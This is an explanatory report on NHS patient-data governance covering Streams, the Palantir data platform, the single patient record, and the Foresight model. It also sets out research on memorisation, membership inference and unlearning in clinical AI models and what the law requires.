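All these systems need someone to decide whether a project counts as care. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, decided wrongly. That September it agreed to work with DeepMind, Google's AI company, on Streams, a phone app that would alert doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up in blood tests. From November the trust sent DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, including years of past data. It didn't ask the patients, because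 it reasoned that the app was for direct care and so implied consent was enough.

Streams ran a standard NHS formula that compares a patient's latest blood test with earlier ones, and did not use AI. The trust could say, with some justification, that the earlier results have to be ready for everyone because nobody knows in advance who will arrive with failing kidneys. It could add that releasing a medical app without testing it on realistic data would be reckless.

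Caldicott, as National Data Guardian, rejected the trust's reasoning in a letter of February 2017. She said the trust had sent the records so that DeepMind could test the app, not to care for the patients, who would not reasonably have expected this. In July the Information Commissioner found that the trust had broken data protection law by telling patients too little and by sharing 1.6 million records, an excessive number for a test. The trust signed an undertaking to fix the problems. It was not fined and could keep using Streams.

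Caldicott's test depends on how the data is being used at the time. DeepMind's use of the records was secondary while it tested the app, but could become direct care once a doctor relied on the app to treat a patient. The trust had instead considered the project's eventual aim. By that standard, nearly any medical AI could train on patient records as direct care, because nearly all of it is meant to help patients.

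An opt-out by purpose would not have protected anyone here, because the trust had classed the transfer as care and would have had no reason to check whether patients had opted out. The organisation that wants the data usually decides what kind of use it is, before the opt-out applies. In this case, journalists and then two outside bodies had to correct the classification.

### The Federated Data Platform

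The Federated Data Platform raises the same problem on a national scale. It is software, supplied by a Palantir-led group of companies, that sits on top of separate NHS datasets and lets staff see them together. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that each hospital trust or regional planning body that takes part has its own version and is the data controller for it, and that NHS England runs a national one. NHS England awarded the contract in 2023, for up to £330 million over seven years.

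Some uses of the platform are plainly care, such as finding a free operating theatre for a patient who needs surgery. Others look like planning. Regional bodies may use it to find out which groups have worse health, and NHS England may use it to plan services nationally. Ministers nevertheless say that the national data opt-out does not apply, and official statements have given three different reasons:

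- Direct care: in a written answer, Smyth (2025), in *NHS*, told MPs that confidential patient information appeared only in local versions and only for direct care.
- No identifiable data: the same answer says that the national version does not use confidential patient information. NHS bodies remove names and NHS numbers before they share data with it.
- Legal duty: the platform also includes the National Data Integration Tenant, where NHS England does process identifiable data, to make national dashboards. A government reply to a petition, which repetition.me reproduces, says the opt-out does not apply there because the Health Secretary has directed NHS England to do this.

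Each reason matches one of the limits in Caldicott's model, and each is defensible alone. Together they mean that a patient who has opted out of "research and planning" still cannot opt out of a platform whose official purposes include planning. By June 2026 the official position was slightly weaker. Mathieson (2026), in *NHS patients can't opt out of Palantir's data platform*, reports that the minister Preet Kaur Gill told an MP the opt-out did not currently apply "in most cases" because the data were for direct care. She added that individual trusts could choose not to use the platform.

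Running a hospital can reasonably be seen as part of caring for its patients. A waiting list that left out everyone who had opted out would be useless, and dangerous for those patients. In June 2026 Dr Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, compared the platform's work to a consultant reading a referred patient's notes, which patients don't expect to be asked permission for. The comparison fits a waiting list quite well but a national dashboard rather badly. If everything that helps run the service counts as care, the opt-out covers hardly any planning.

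The government could change the promise openly instead of stretching the definition of care to get much the same result without asking anyone. Most of the core group in its own engagement exercise were willing to drop the opt-out for planning, so it might find more support for that than it expects.

Byrne's statement also addressed who could see identifiable information. According to the privacy assessment that NHS England showed her office, only NHS staff could see it, but in fact some contractors' staff could too, in the National Data Integration Tenant. In an update of 28 July, the National Data Guardian (2026) reported that NHS England had admitted the error and apologised. NHS England says the access is technically necessary, but Byrne's office cannot verify this. McDonald (2026) reports in *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir* that Gill had also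 apologised to the health committee.

The same update removed the passage on the opt-out, on the grounds that it was outside the statement's scope and could cause confusion. This left the public with one fewer independent view on whether the opt-out should apply to the platform.

Opt-outs by purpose also do not help people who object to the company. A contractor can handle data used for direct care, and the patient's choice does not depend on which contractor it is. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 44,000 people have instead filed formal objections under data protection law. Many others seem to have used the national opt-out, if Frith is right that interest in the platform explains the 60,000. According to the government, those opt-outs do not keep any records out of the platform. They take the records out of medical research instead, where Palantir may have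 no part. As in 2021, people are using the only opt-out they have heard of, and it does not match their objection.

In a July 2026 letter, the Commons health committee urged the government to drop the platform and warned that mistrust of Palantir could deter patients from sharing data (Health Tech World, *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*, 2026). Frith told MPs in November that the contract would run until 2029 and that the search for a replacement would begin in the second half of 2027 (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" but did not say whether Palantir could bid again. Hegarty, writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026), welcomed the end date but objected that ministers could have ended the contract at once. Neither the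 end date nor the objections to Palantir change whether the opt-out applies.

### The Health Bill and the single patient record

The Health Bill, which the government introduced in May 2026, would let the Health Secretary make regulations to create a single patient record, connecting the records that GPs, hospitals and social care providers hold on each person in England. Staff treating a patient would see these records together, and so would the patient, through the NHS App. Ministers say the data would stay in their present systems, which would be linked. The regulations could compel organisations to share data, fine those that refuse, and set aside the duty of confidentiality. The government would have to consult on the regulations, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve them, according to Hill Dickinson's *The Single Patient Record* (2026).

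Ministers present the record as a tool for direct care. The UK government's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet, states that the bill gives no new legal power to use data for planning or research. But the record could supply data for those purposes wherever a separate legal basis already exists, such as the regulations behind section 251. The fact sheet lists new treatments and "real-time" planning among the benefits of this use. The government aims for all patients to see a core set of their data from 2028, and for the full record to cover everyone by 2030.

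The government has learned something from care.data. Pulse's *Single patient record to include primary, secondary and social care data* reports that the health department, in its impact assessment, says it needs specific legal powers because of the public controversies over two earlier GP databases. Those powers deal with the legal basis, which was never care.data's main weakness.

The type 1 opt-out looks the most vulnerable. It has no effect on sharing for direct care, so it would not stop a GP record from joining the single patient record. Once that record could be used for other purposes, only the national opt-out, with its exceptions, would protect patients who had opted out, unless the regulations carried type 1 over. The government is also reviewing the national opt-out and may change the regulations behind section 251 to speed up researchers' access to data.

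Ministers have also not decided whether patients will be able to opt out of the single patient record, though they can opt out of the Summary Care Record, which holds much less. Understanding Patient Data's *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a briefing for MPs written with two charity bodies that support the research use of health data, calls for a decision on this. It also calls for limits set in law, including a ban on using identifiable data for insurance or marketing without consent, and different safeguards for care, research and AI development. It cites care.data as proof that a lawful scheme can still fail.

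Campaigners want more than that. medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) proposes an amendment stating that the record exists to process patient information for patient care. The group's *Second Reading of the Health Bill* calls for a clear opt-out in the statute, on the grounds that officials would otherwise weaken it. medConfidential has called the record a new brand for Palantir's platform. According to the fact sheet, there will be several suppliers, with none dominant, and the government has not chosen any. Both accounts could be partly true, since a platform that already links NHS datasets would be an obvious candidate for some of the work.

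GPs worry mainly about control. In BMA's *GPs have 'real concerns' over Single Patient Record* (2026), David Wrigley of its GP committee asked for clarity that GPs would keep oversight of patients' records. Wes Streeting, the former health secretary, told MPs that the government must "face down powerful producer interests on patient data" (Nation.Cymru, *Streeting calls on Government to 'face down' powerful interests over NHS data*). Streeting has a point about care, since an emergency doctor may badly need a record that a practice is slow to share. His argument is much weaker for secondary uses, where GPs have often been the only people able to say no on a patient's behalf.

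The bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October 2026, when the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) called for further scrutiny and amendment. In the Commons committee, some members had proposed a health data charter to govern sharing across the NHS, and one of them warned that privacy concerns could derail a record that everyone agreed was needed (Beyond the Vote, *Health Bill (Fourteenth sitting)*). Much of what patients would want to know, including who must share data and who could see it, depends on regulations that have not yet been made.

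## Foresight: an AI model trained on pooled patient records

During the pandemic England built the national collection of GP records that care.data had failed to create, and researchers later used those records to train an AI model called Foresight. Foresight is a generative model like the ones behind chatbots, but it predicts the next event in a patient's medical history instead of the next word. Its developers announced it in May 2025. NHS England paused the model within a month because GPs' representatives objected that nobody had told them about it.

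Foresight had protections that care.data acquired only after the public outcry. The researchers worked in a secure data environment, the records carried codes instead of names, and the data stayed under NHS England's control. The dispute over Foresight was about what the NHS had promised to use the records for, and who had the right to approve a new use.

### A model of patients' histories

Researchers at King's College London and University College London first built Foresight from hospital records. *Foresight* (2022) describes a model that used free text as well as coded entries and covered both physical and mental health. In one test, five clinicians invented patients and judged the model's forecasts for them.

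The national version uses only the codes in patients' records. Ellershaw (2025), one of the developers, calls it the first model of its kind on the scale of a whole population in the slides *UK AI 2025*, and outlines the method in a poster. Software turns each person's coded history into a sequence of tokens, the units a language model processes in place of words. For example, a history might list type 2 diabetes, a prescription for metformin, a COVID-19 vaccination, and then a hospital admission for an infected foot. In training, the model is given the first three events and has to predict the fourth. If it gives the admission a low probability, the training software adjusts the model slightly. This process repeats at every step of every history.

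Once trained, the model can take a new patient history and rank the most likely next events. Adding one of these events to the history and repeating the prediction produces a possible future several events long. The researchers then compare the forecasts with what happened to real patients. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the project used Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for others to build on.

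NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the training data covered 57 million people and over 10 billion events, of more than 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. That is about 175 events per person. Ellershaw's slides give about 8 billion events from eight datasets, perhaps because they count the data at a different stage. The events included diagnoses, medications, procedures and hospital admissions, but not clinicians' notes, blood tests or scans, so the team calls the dataset "broad but shallow". Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power, and NHS England says neither could see the data or the model.

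### From GP practices to the training data

The GP records came from a collection called GP Data for Pandemic Planning and Research, which the NHS began in 2020 and which is still running. It used GPES, the extraction service that care.data had been waiting for. NHS England's *GP data for consented research service* confirms that the legal direction behind the collection covers only COVID-19 purposes.

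NHS England made these records, linked to hospital and other data, available to a COVID-19 research consortium brought together by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). One agreement covered all the consortium's research, which examined how other health conditions affect COVID-19 and how COVID-19 affects them. *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), NHS England's minutes of a meeting on 12 June 2025, lists 16 universities as data controllers under this agreement. The GP Profession Advisory Group, through which members of the BMA and the RCGP advise on uses of GP data, had considered the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021.

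After that the consortium approved its own projects. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the Information Commissioner, quotes the consortium's written procedure. Researchers sent a proposal to the consortium's Approvals and Oversight Board, which took about a month on average to decide, and the centre listed approved projects on its website. medConfidential says Foresight began in 2023 and was one of more than 100 projects to go through this process.

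### The opt-outs that applied

According to the same complaint, the NHS excluded patients with a type 1 opt-out from the pandemic GP collection but did not apply the national data opt-out, because it has an exception for the pandemic. medConfidential accepts that the exception was legitimate for genuine pandemic work.

NHS England's minutes on Foresight and on the consortium's later projects do not mention opt-outs, so this account depends mainly on a campaign group that opposed the project, though it is consistent with the opt-out rules. Even without the pandemic, the national opt-out would probably not have affected Foresight, because it also does not apply to de-identified records or to data that the Health Secretary directs NHS England to collect.

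No form let patients choose whether their records could be used to train AI. Someone who had told the NHS not to use their information for "research and planning" could still have their records, including their GP record, in the training data. If there are about 3.4 million national opt-outs and 2 million type 1 opt-outs, at least 1.4 million people have only the national one. These figures are rough and come from slightly different dates, but the group must have been large. Even someone with both opt-outs could have had their hospital admissions included.

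### The announcement and the pause

The universities announced the project on 7 May 2025, with approving quotations from two cabinet ministers. NHS England's *AGD minutes 15th May 2025* (2025) shows that the Advisory Group for Data, which advises NHS England on data requests, heard about Foresight a week later. The group learned that this use of data was "novel" and that NHS England was still working on the governance for such projects. The researchers already had the data and were training the model.

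In May 2025 the joint IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP wrote to NHS England to question whether Foresight was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. David Wrigley of the BMA told Digital Health News in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) that doctors' representatives had not known anyone was training an AI model on GP records from the COVID-19 collection. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the RCGP, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (full statement in RCGP, 2025).

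NHS England agreed to the pause at the start of June, while its data protection officer carried out a review. It also replied that the GP Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the agreement. The group had done so, but it last saw the agreement in July 2021, two years before Meta released Llama 2. The doctors on the group had considered a programme of COVID-19 research and could not have had this model in mind. The two sides were not really contradicting each other, because the GP bodies knew about the agreement but had not heard of the project.

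NHS England could tell GPs about a change of purpose. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that, in the month Foresight was announced, NHS England wrote to practices about opening OpenSAFELY, the platform the pandemic juries had preferred, to research beyond COVID-19.

### The researchers' case

The team's best argument is that training on smaller datasets can leave some patients out of medical AI. Chris Tomlinson of UCL, who co-led the research, says in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) that a model meant to help every patient must be trained on every condition. For a disease that affects one person in 100,000, a dataset of a million people would contain about ten cases, while Foresight's would contain about 570. A larger sample also helps represent small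 ethnic groups, whose records are thinly spread across individual hospitals.

Adding more people's records does not automatically correct a bias in the data. If doctors tend to miss a disease in some group, its members will have fewer recorded diagnoses, and a model that predicts the next code will learn to predict fewer for them. The team planned to test the model's predictions against real outcomes, but the outcome data also leave out missed diagnoses.

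The project also had more safeguards than its opponents tend to mention. Only approved researchers could work in the secure environment. The trained model had to stay there along with the records, and NHS staff had to check any results before release. Members of the public took part in the consortium's approval process, and one who had helped to review Foresight welcomed its focus on transparency. This was real involvement, but a small number of people chosen by the centre cannot replace public discussion of whether to train AI on everyone's records. They also could not tell GP practices about the project.

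medConfidential doubts that the data were as safe as the announcement implied. The Information Commissioner's guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal data, yet one of the ministers had called these records "anonymised". Dates of medical events stayed in the records, and the campaign group repeated its earlier point that a mother's dates of childbirth can single her out. It added a question specific to AI, which was how the team would show that a file several gigabytes in size held no personal data of its own. The complaint says nobody had assessed this. But medConfidential also conceded that the model was still in a locked folder under NHS England's control, and saw no urgency. Nobody has reported a breach.

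### The COVID-19 limit

Whether Foresight broke a promise depends on whether it was COVID-19 research. The announcement gave hospitalisation, heart attacks and new diagnoses as examples of what the model might predict, and described better planning across the NHS as a future benefit. It also says that the model's scope is "currently restricted to COVID-related research". According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a polemical post from 2026, the press briefing barely mentioned this limit, and the organisations involved edited their web pages to stress it after the row began. King's may therefore have changed its text since May 2025.

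Whether Foresight stayed within the COVID-19 limit depends on what counts as the purpose of a general model. The team trained it on events of every kind, but the tests they had run by the time of the pause were on COVID-19 outcomes, direct and indirect. The model was within the limit if judged by those tests, but judged by its training it was a model of English patients' health in general, which COVID-19 had made possible. The broader reading seems closer to what the developers were building, because they hoped to widen the model's scope later. I can see why the researchers disagreed, because a model of the effects of COVID-19 first has to learn something about ordinary illness.

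An independent panel could have settled this in advance. On 12 June 2025 the Advisory Group for Data gave its views on the last eight projects that the consortium had lined up, and its minutes show the test it would probably have applied. It supported a study of the pandemic's effect on stroke and dementia, but not one on emergency visits for dental problems, because COVID-19 was "not sufficiently central". The minutes show that the group supported four of the eight projects, although medConfidential says that it turned down a majority. The consortium had backed all eight before this first outside check.

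Foresight was not among them, and the group never published a view on it. The test the group used that day would have made it hard to approve a model trained on 40,000 types of event.

### Who approved the project

HDR UK's centre selected the projects, but the agreement named universities as data controllers, and NHS England held the data. medConfidential argues that HDR UK was the real decision-maker. NHS England's public register does not list Foresight. NHS England stated there that the agreement did not allow sub-licensing, so a reader would have had no reason to expect unlisted projects under it. According to the complaint, a patient who wanted to know about Foresight would have had to find the website of a heart research centre.

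NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025) adds that the research team had already been told to start no new projects under the agreement, and that NHS England promised to make such projects more visible in future. With these steps, NHS England in effect admitted that the arrangement was no longer useful. It made sense in 2020, when researchers needed answers within weeks and the purpose was obvious. By 2023 the emergency was over, but the consortium was applying the same quick procedure to a project that NHS England later called novel.

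Unlike care.data, which NHS England launched without finishing its rules, Foresight had rules in place, and GPs had a seat on the group that applied them. But their approval covered a programme, and the novel use arrived two years later as a project inside it. AI makes this more likely, because developers can use a dataset collected for one set of questions to train a model that answers many others. The agreement could easily have required any new kind of processing to return to the GP group.

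### The reviews

Nobody seems to have published the result of the data protection officer's review. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) records only that the panel received a spoken update on Foresight in a confidential session. A month earlier, medConfidential had complained that the review's question was too narrow and that NHS England was investigating a decision it already believed to be right.

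The Information Commissioner's Office has not published a decision either. It did correspond with NHS England about the model. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records a request for those letters, and the office released only part of what it held. The only account of the outcome is medConfidential's 2026 post. According to the post, the office was already looking into a complaint from the BMA, and HDR UK told it that NHS England had made all the decisions. The post says the office then found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which ended much of the campaigners' complaint. It also says the office accepted NHS England's position on the COVID-19 limit, a position that relied on HDR UK's assurances. The post adds that the office found the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but does not explain how this fits with the rest.

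If this is accurate, the regulator decided who was responsible but did not test the purpose for itself. medConfidential now thinks that HDR UK misled the regulator, because the team's later paper lists HDR UK as the first contact for researchers who want access to the data. A contact address is weak evidence of legal responsibility. The evidence that HDR UK's centre chose the projects is much stronger, and the announcement credits the centre's approval process.

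### The 2026 direction on pandemic GP data

In October 2025 Pulse reported in *Government poised to allow GP patient data access beyond 'pandemic only' scope* that Wes Streeting, then Health Secretary, was about to lift the COVID-19 limit with a legal direction. Digital Health News reported in *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025) that doctors' representatives had warned that reusing the data without asking patients could damage fragile trust. The direction took effect in February 2026. medConfidential called it a broken promise to patients in its *Process note on the GPES Data for Consented Research Direction* (2026).

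NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) allows patient data to be shared only with approved studies, and only for participants who have explicitly agreed to share it with that study. For an adult who cannot decide, a consultee (someone who advises on the person's wishes) can say that the person would have wanted to take part. The direction does not allow a project like Foresight, which used 57 million people's records without asking for their consent. It mainly benefits long-running studies such as UK Biobank, whose volunteers have agreed to let researchers follow their health.

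medConfidential's *The Biobank Direction* (2025) says that type 1 opt-outs still apply. A volunteer who has one would therefore have no GP record in the collection to share, even after agreeing to the study. That is probably not what every such volunteer wants, and study organisers would do well to mention it.

The government's defence is good as far as the volunteers are concerned. The objection is stronger on behalf of GPs, who had supplied the whole population's records on the understanding that the NHS would use them for COVID-19. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) explains that the new direction covers data it has already collected. The direction requires NHS England to share these data, so practices cannot withhold them. A later Health Secretary could use the same power to add another purpose, including AI training without individual consent.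 Unlike with Foresight, the government did at least change the rule before the new use began, and NHS England updated its public notice in the same month.

### The 2026 preprint

The team described its work in a preprint, a paper released before peer review, in August 2026. According to the long extracts that medConfidential quotes, the researchers had trained several versions of the model by the time of the pause, including one on the full dataset. They had predicted COVID-19 outcomes and run a first evaluation, but had not yet asked NHS England to release the aggregate predictions from the secure environment.

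When the ministers praised the model in May 2025, its national results had not passed the checks required before anyone outside could see them. King's mostly described what the model "could" do. NHS England's case study went further, saying that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" for healthcare. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) concludes that the project has no evidence of success. That is fair for the national model, but the earlier hospital version had published results.

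medConfidential also noticed that the preprint's list of datasets leaves out the one in which the NHS had gathered its best information on ethnicity. This matters for a project that justified using everyone's records partly by what it would do for minorities. The team may have relied on the ethnicity codes in other datasets, which are less reliable.

The project was still paused when that post appeared. Other scientists may never be able to check the model by retraining it. In June 2025, the Advisory Group for Data had warned that the training data for models built under the same agreement would not be readily available once the programme ended.

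## What an opt-out removes from a dataset and from a trained model

The effect of an opt-out depends on what has already been done with the patient's record. A patient who opts out today can keep her record out of some future datasets. But if hers was among the 57 million records that researchers used to train Foresight, opting out does not change the existing model.

### Before training

If the woman with diabetes and an infected foot from the earlier example objects before anyone collects her GP record, the extraction software skips it and nobody further along has to do anything. An objection is easiest to honour at this stage, but it also removes her from every later use of the GP data, including a study of diabetic foot infections that she might have been glad to help. If the data centre receives only a count of objectors, as under type 1, it can't tell researchers what kind of people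 are missing.

When the data centre links records, it still holds the patient's identifiers, so it can find and delete both her diabetes code and her hospital stay if her opt-out covers hospital data. The type 1 opt-out did not. Once the centre has replaced her identifiers with a pseudonym, it can find her records only if it has kept the key that connects pseudonyms to people. Destroying the key protects everyone slightly better against re-identification, but the centre can then no longer act on a late objection.

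When the centre releases a dataset, it can easily check a list and leave out a patient who has opted out. Removing records from copies already sent out is harder, as HSCIC found when it had to chase recipients in 2016. A secure data environment avoids most of this problem, because researchers have no copies to return. Her deletion takes effect from the next analysis, but published findings stay as they are.

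### Why training is different

Some results allow exact deletion of one patient's data. Suppose 1,000 patients stayed in hospital for an average of 5 days, and one of them, who later opts out, stayed for 7. The average without her is (1,000 × 5 − 7) / 999, or about 4.998 days. This works because an average depends only on a total and a count, and her 7 days are a separate part of the total.

A neural network doesn't store a total from which one patient's record can be subtracted. Its parameters are millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts a little after each batch of records. The adjustment for one record depends on all the records that came before it and affects the adjustments for all those that come after. Deleting every copy of the training data would leave the parameters unchanged. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a 2026 review, describes removing personal data from a dataset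 as straightforward and identifies models that have already used the data as the real difficulty.

For most patients, the trace a record leaves in a trained model may not matter much. One patient's record helps the model to associate diabetes with foot infections, for example, but thousands of other records would have done that without it. The worry is memorisation, where a model retains something specific to one person.

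### Memorisation in models of coded records

Memorisation is hard to measure in medicine because a good model should be able to guess things about patients. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a model ought to suggest tuberculosis. If the patient instead has only high blood pressure and knee pain, and the model suggests tuberculosis because the training data included that patient's diagnosis, it has leaked a medical record.

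Researchers tested a model similar in type to Foresight, trained on de-identified hospital records from Boston. They gave it part of a patient's history, generated many possible continuations, and flagged the patient if a sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of them. When the model had only the patient's age, they flagged no one. When it had the first 50 codes of the record, they flagged 202 patients for mental health diagnoses, and 72% of those predictions were correct.

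Some of these predictions were ones a doctor might make, such as HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell. Others were harder to explain. The model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when the prompt included little except a history of falls. To test whether the model had memorised a patient's record, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised the record. In the cases they illustrate, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. They recommend closer checks for patients with rare diagnoses and for people over 85, whose records are easier to recognise.

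A cleaner method is to plant information that no medical knowledge could predict. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, added a random label, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 patients' records. They trained a model on these records and tested whether it could recover the labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.5 for patients who were not. A model they deliberately overtrained on just 1,000 patients scored 1.0, so the method can detect strong memorisation.

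The score of 0.549 is small but real, and it comes from information about individuals that had no medical reason to be in the model. It was far too weak to infer any one patient's label reliably. Stibbe and colleagues also tried to make the model reveal a diagnosis of depression by prompting it with just enough of each patient's history to be unique. The diagnosis came up in 16.4% of attempts for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients outside it. But the prompts were short, and in many records depression appeared too late for the test to reach it.

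These results don't rule out memorisation in Foresight. The model in this study had about 50 million parameters, far fewer than any version of Llama 2, which the Foresight team built on. The random-label test also requires training a second model with the labels added, which would be expensive for a national dataset. Stibbe and colleagues want tests that work on an existing model.

### Memorisation in models of doctors' notes

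Models trained on free text can leak much more. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained an existing language model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors, then examined what different people might extract from it.

Someone who knew only public facts, such as age and occupation, learned nothing useful. But when they supplied the details on an appointment reminder (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor and the practice), the model reproduced text from that patient's notes word for word in 95.9% of attempts. Among attempts that mentioned abortion, the model also distinguished patients who had had one from those who had not, with a score of 0.91 on the same scale. For matched patients whose notes were not in the training data, the score was 0.29 lower, so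 most of this ability came from the patients' own records.

The study probably overstates the danger of a typical project, because the notes still included names and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis. Also, 36% of the text the model reproduced was boilerplate, such as a standard list of normal findings. Even so, these results differ greatly from those for coded records. This gives some support to the decision to leave free text out of both care.data and Foresight, though the models also differed in size and training.

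Repetition makes the problem worse. Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, and more than a third of the revealing passages in this study appeared in several of the patient's notes. Developers commonly remove exact duplicates before training, but that may not be enough. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Near-copies are common in real data, and the usual filters miss them. To honour a patient's objection, a developer therefore has to find every note that repeats her history, including notes in other people's records.

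A weaker kind of leak reveals to an outsider only that someone's record was in the training data. Testing for this is called membership inference, and *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, 2025) reports limited but measurable success against a clinical language model in preliminary work. Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis, for example if a hospital trained the model only on patients from its HIV clinic.

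### When the patient meets the model

The woman with diabetes may one day be a patient at a hospital that uses the model trained on her records. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on a patient's old records affects a model's predictions on that patient's later ones. The researchers trained 200 models on each of four datasets of heart traces, chest X-rays and emergency records, giving each model a random half of the patients. For any patient, about 100 models had trained on the old records and about 100 had not, so the researchers could compare the two groups' predictions on the same later records.

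Some predictions moved towards the patient's earlier health. If a person with years of normal heart traces in the training data came in with a heart attack, models trained on those traces would give the heart attack a lower probability. In simulated use, models were significantly worse at detecting a new condition in people whose past records they had trained on. For people whose health had not changed, the models appeared more accurate than they were.

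The effect was usually small and became rarer over time, but in one dataset it was still detectable more than 25 years after a patient's last training record. It depended heavily on the type of model. For emergency records, predictions changed significantly for 2.25% of later records with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and for 0.04% with logistic regression, a much simpler method.

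This gives patients a reason to opt out that is unrelated to privacy. It also gives de-identification a disadvantage as well as a benefit, since the hospital can't easily tell which of its patients were in the training data and need a second opinion. A key linking codes to people would help here too, with the same drawback as before.

### Retraining and unlearning

The certain way to remove someone from a model is to delete their record and retrain the model from the start. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes this as the gold standard, but explains that few developers of large language models do it because of the cost of computing. For the same reason, nobody will repeat a national training run each time one patient objects.

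A version that needs less computation, called SISA, divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. With 20 groups, one objection requires retraining only one model, which can restart from a saved checkpoint. The saving shrinks quickly as objections arrive. If 100 people spread at random across the groups object, the chance that a given group contains none of them is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so almost every model needs retraining. A surge of objections like the one in June 2021 would eliminate the saving.

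SISA also weakens the argument for using everyone's records, because it would spread the 570 or so cases of a very rare disease in Foresight's data across 20 separate models, leaving fewer than 30 for each. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes the method as too resource-intensive for large language models.

Researchers have therefore developed approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model until it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on the data. The most common approach reverses the training process to make the model's answers about a patient less accurate, while a second term in the calculation is meant to keep its answers about everyone else unchanged. Other approaches leave the parameters alone and block certain questions or answers, which may stop an ordinary user from getting the information but does not remove it from the model.

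Researchers test unlearning by comparing the adjusted model with one that never trained on the deleted records. They also try membership inference, which guesses whether a record was in the training data and should do no better than chance, and they check that the model still works for everyone else. Methods that pass one of these tests tend to fail another.

*AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this on medical notes. The researchers trained a language model on 8,820 patients' notes from published case reports, then tried to remove between 5% and 25% of the patients. Two methods left the model about as useful as before, but it could still answer most questions about the patients it should have forgotten. A third removed the answers but damaged the model so badly that it repeated the same words. The fourth kept a reasonable balance between forgetting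 and usefulness when removing up to 15% of patients, but failed at 20%. Models that seemed to have forgotten a patient could sometimes still answer when the researchers asked the question differently.

Unlearning individual patients also worsened the model's output about other patients with the same condition. The woman with diabetes can object before training with almost no effect on anyone else, but if a developer tries to unlearn her record afterwards, the model may become less reliable for other people with diabetic foot infections.

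In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) used real hospital records and also found a trade-off between making a model forget data and keeping it useful. They judged current methods largely unsuited to predicting several diagnoses at once, and most patients ill enough to interest researchers have more than one.

Unlearning can hide information in a model without erasing it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people with postcodes, blood types and other details, trained a model to memorise them, and applied five unlearning methods. After one method, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, yet researchers with full access to its parameters still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. Anyone who downloads an open model has that access, though a member of the public using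 an app does not.

### What the law requires after training

A person who objects after training has a stronger claim over the dataset than over the model. The GDPR, and the version of it that the UK kept after leaving the EU, let people object to some uses of their data and ask for its erasure. But an organisation doing research can refuse to erase data if that would seriously impair the study, and can continue despite an objection if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

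Whether these rights apply to the model depends on whether it contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, declined to assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it, deliberately or through ordinary use, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can even order the developer to delete it.

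The law is much less specific about how to measure that chance. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026), by a team of computer scientists and lawyers, notes that the EU's AI Act sets no threshold for memorisation and concludes that European and American law both give little guidance on matching safeguards to the risk that a particular model will leak. So the answer for the woman with diabetes probably depends on test results. A regulator would have little reason to order retraining if the developer had trained its model lawfully on coded records and the model did as well as the one Stibbe and colleagues tested, but would have good reason if the model reproduced notes for anyone who had an appointment reminder.

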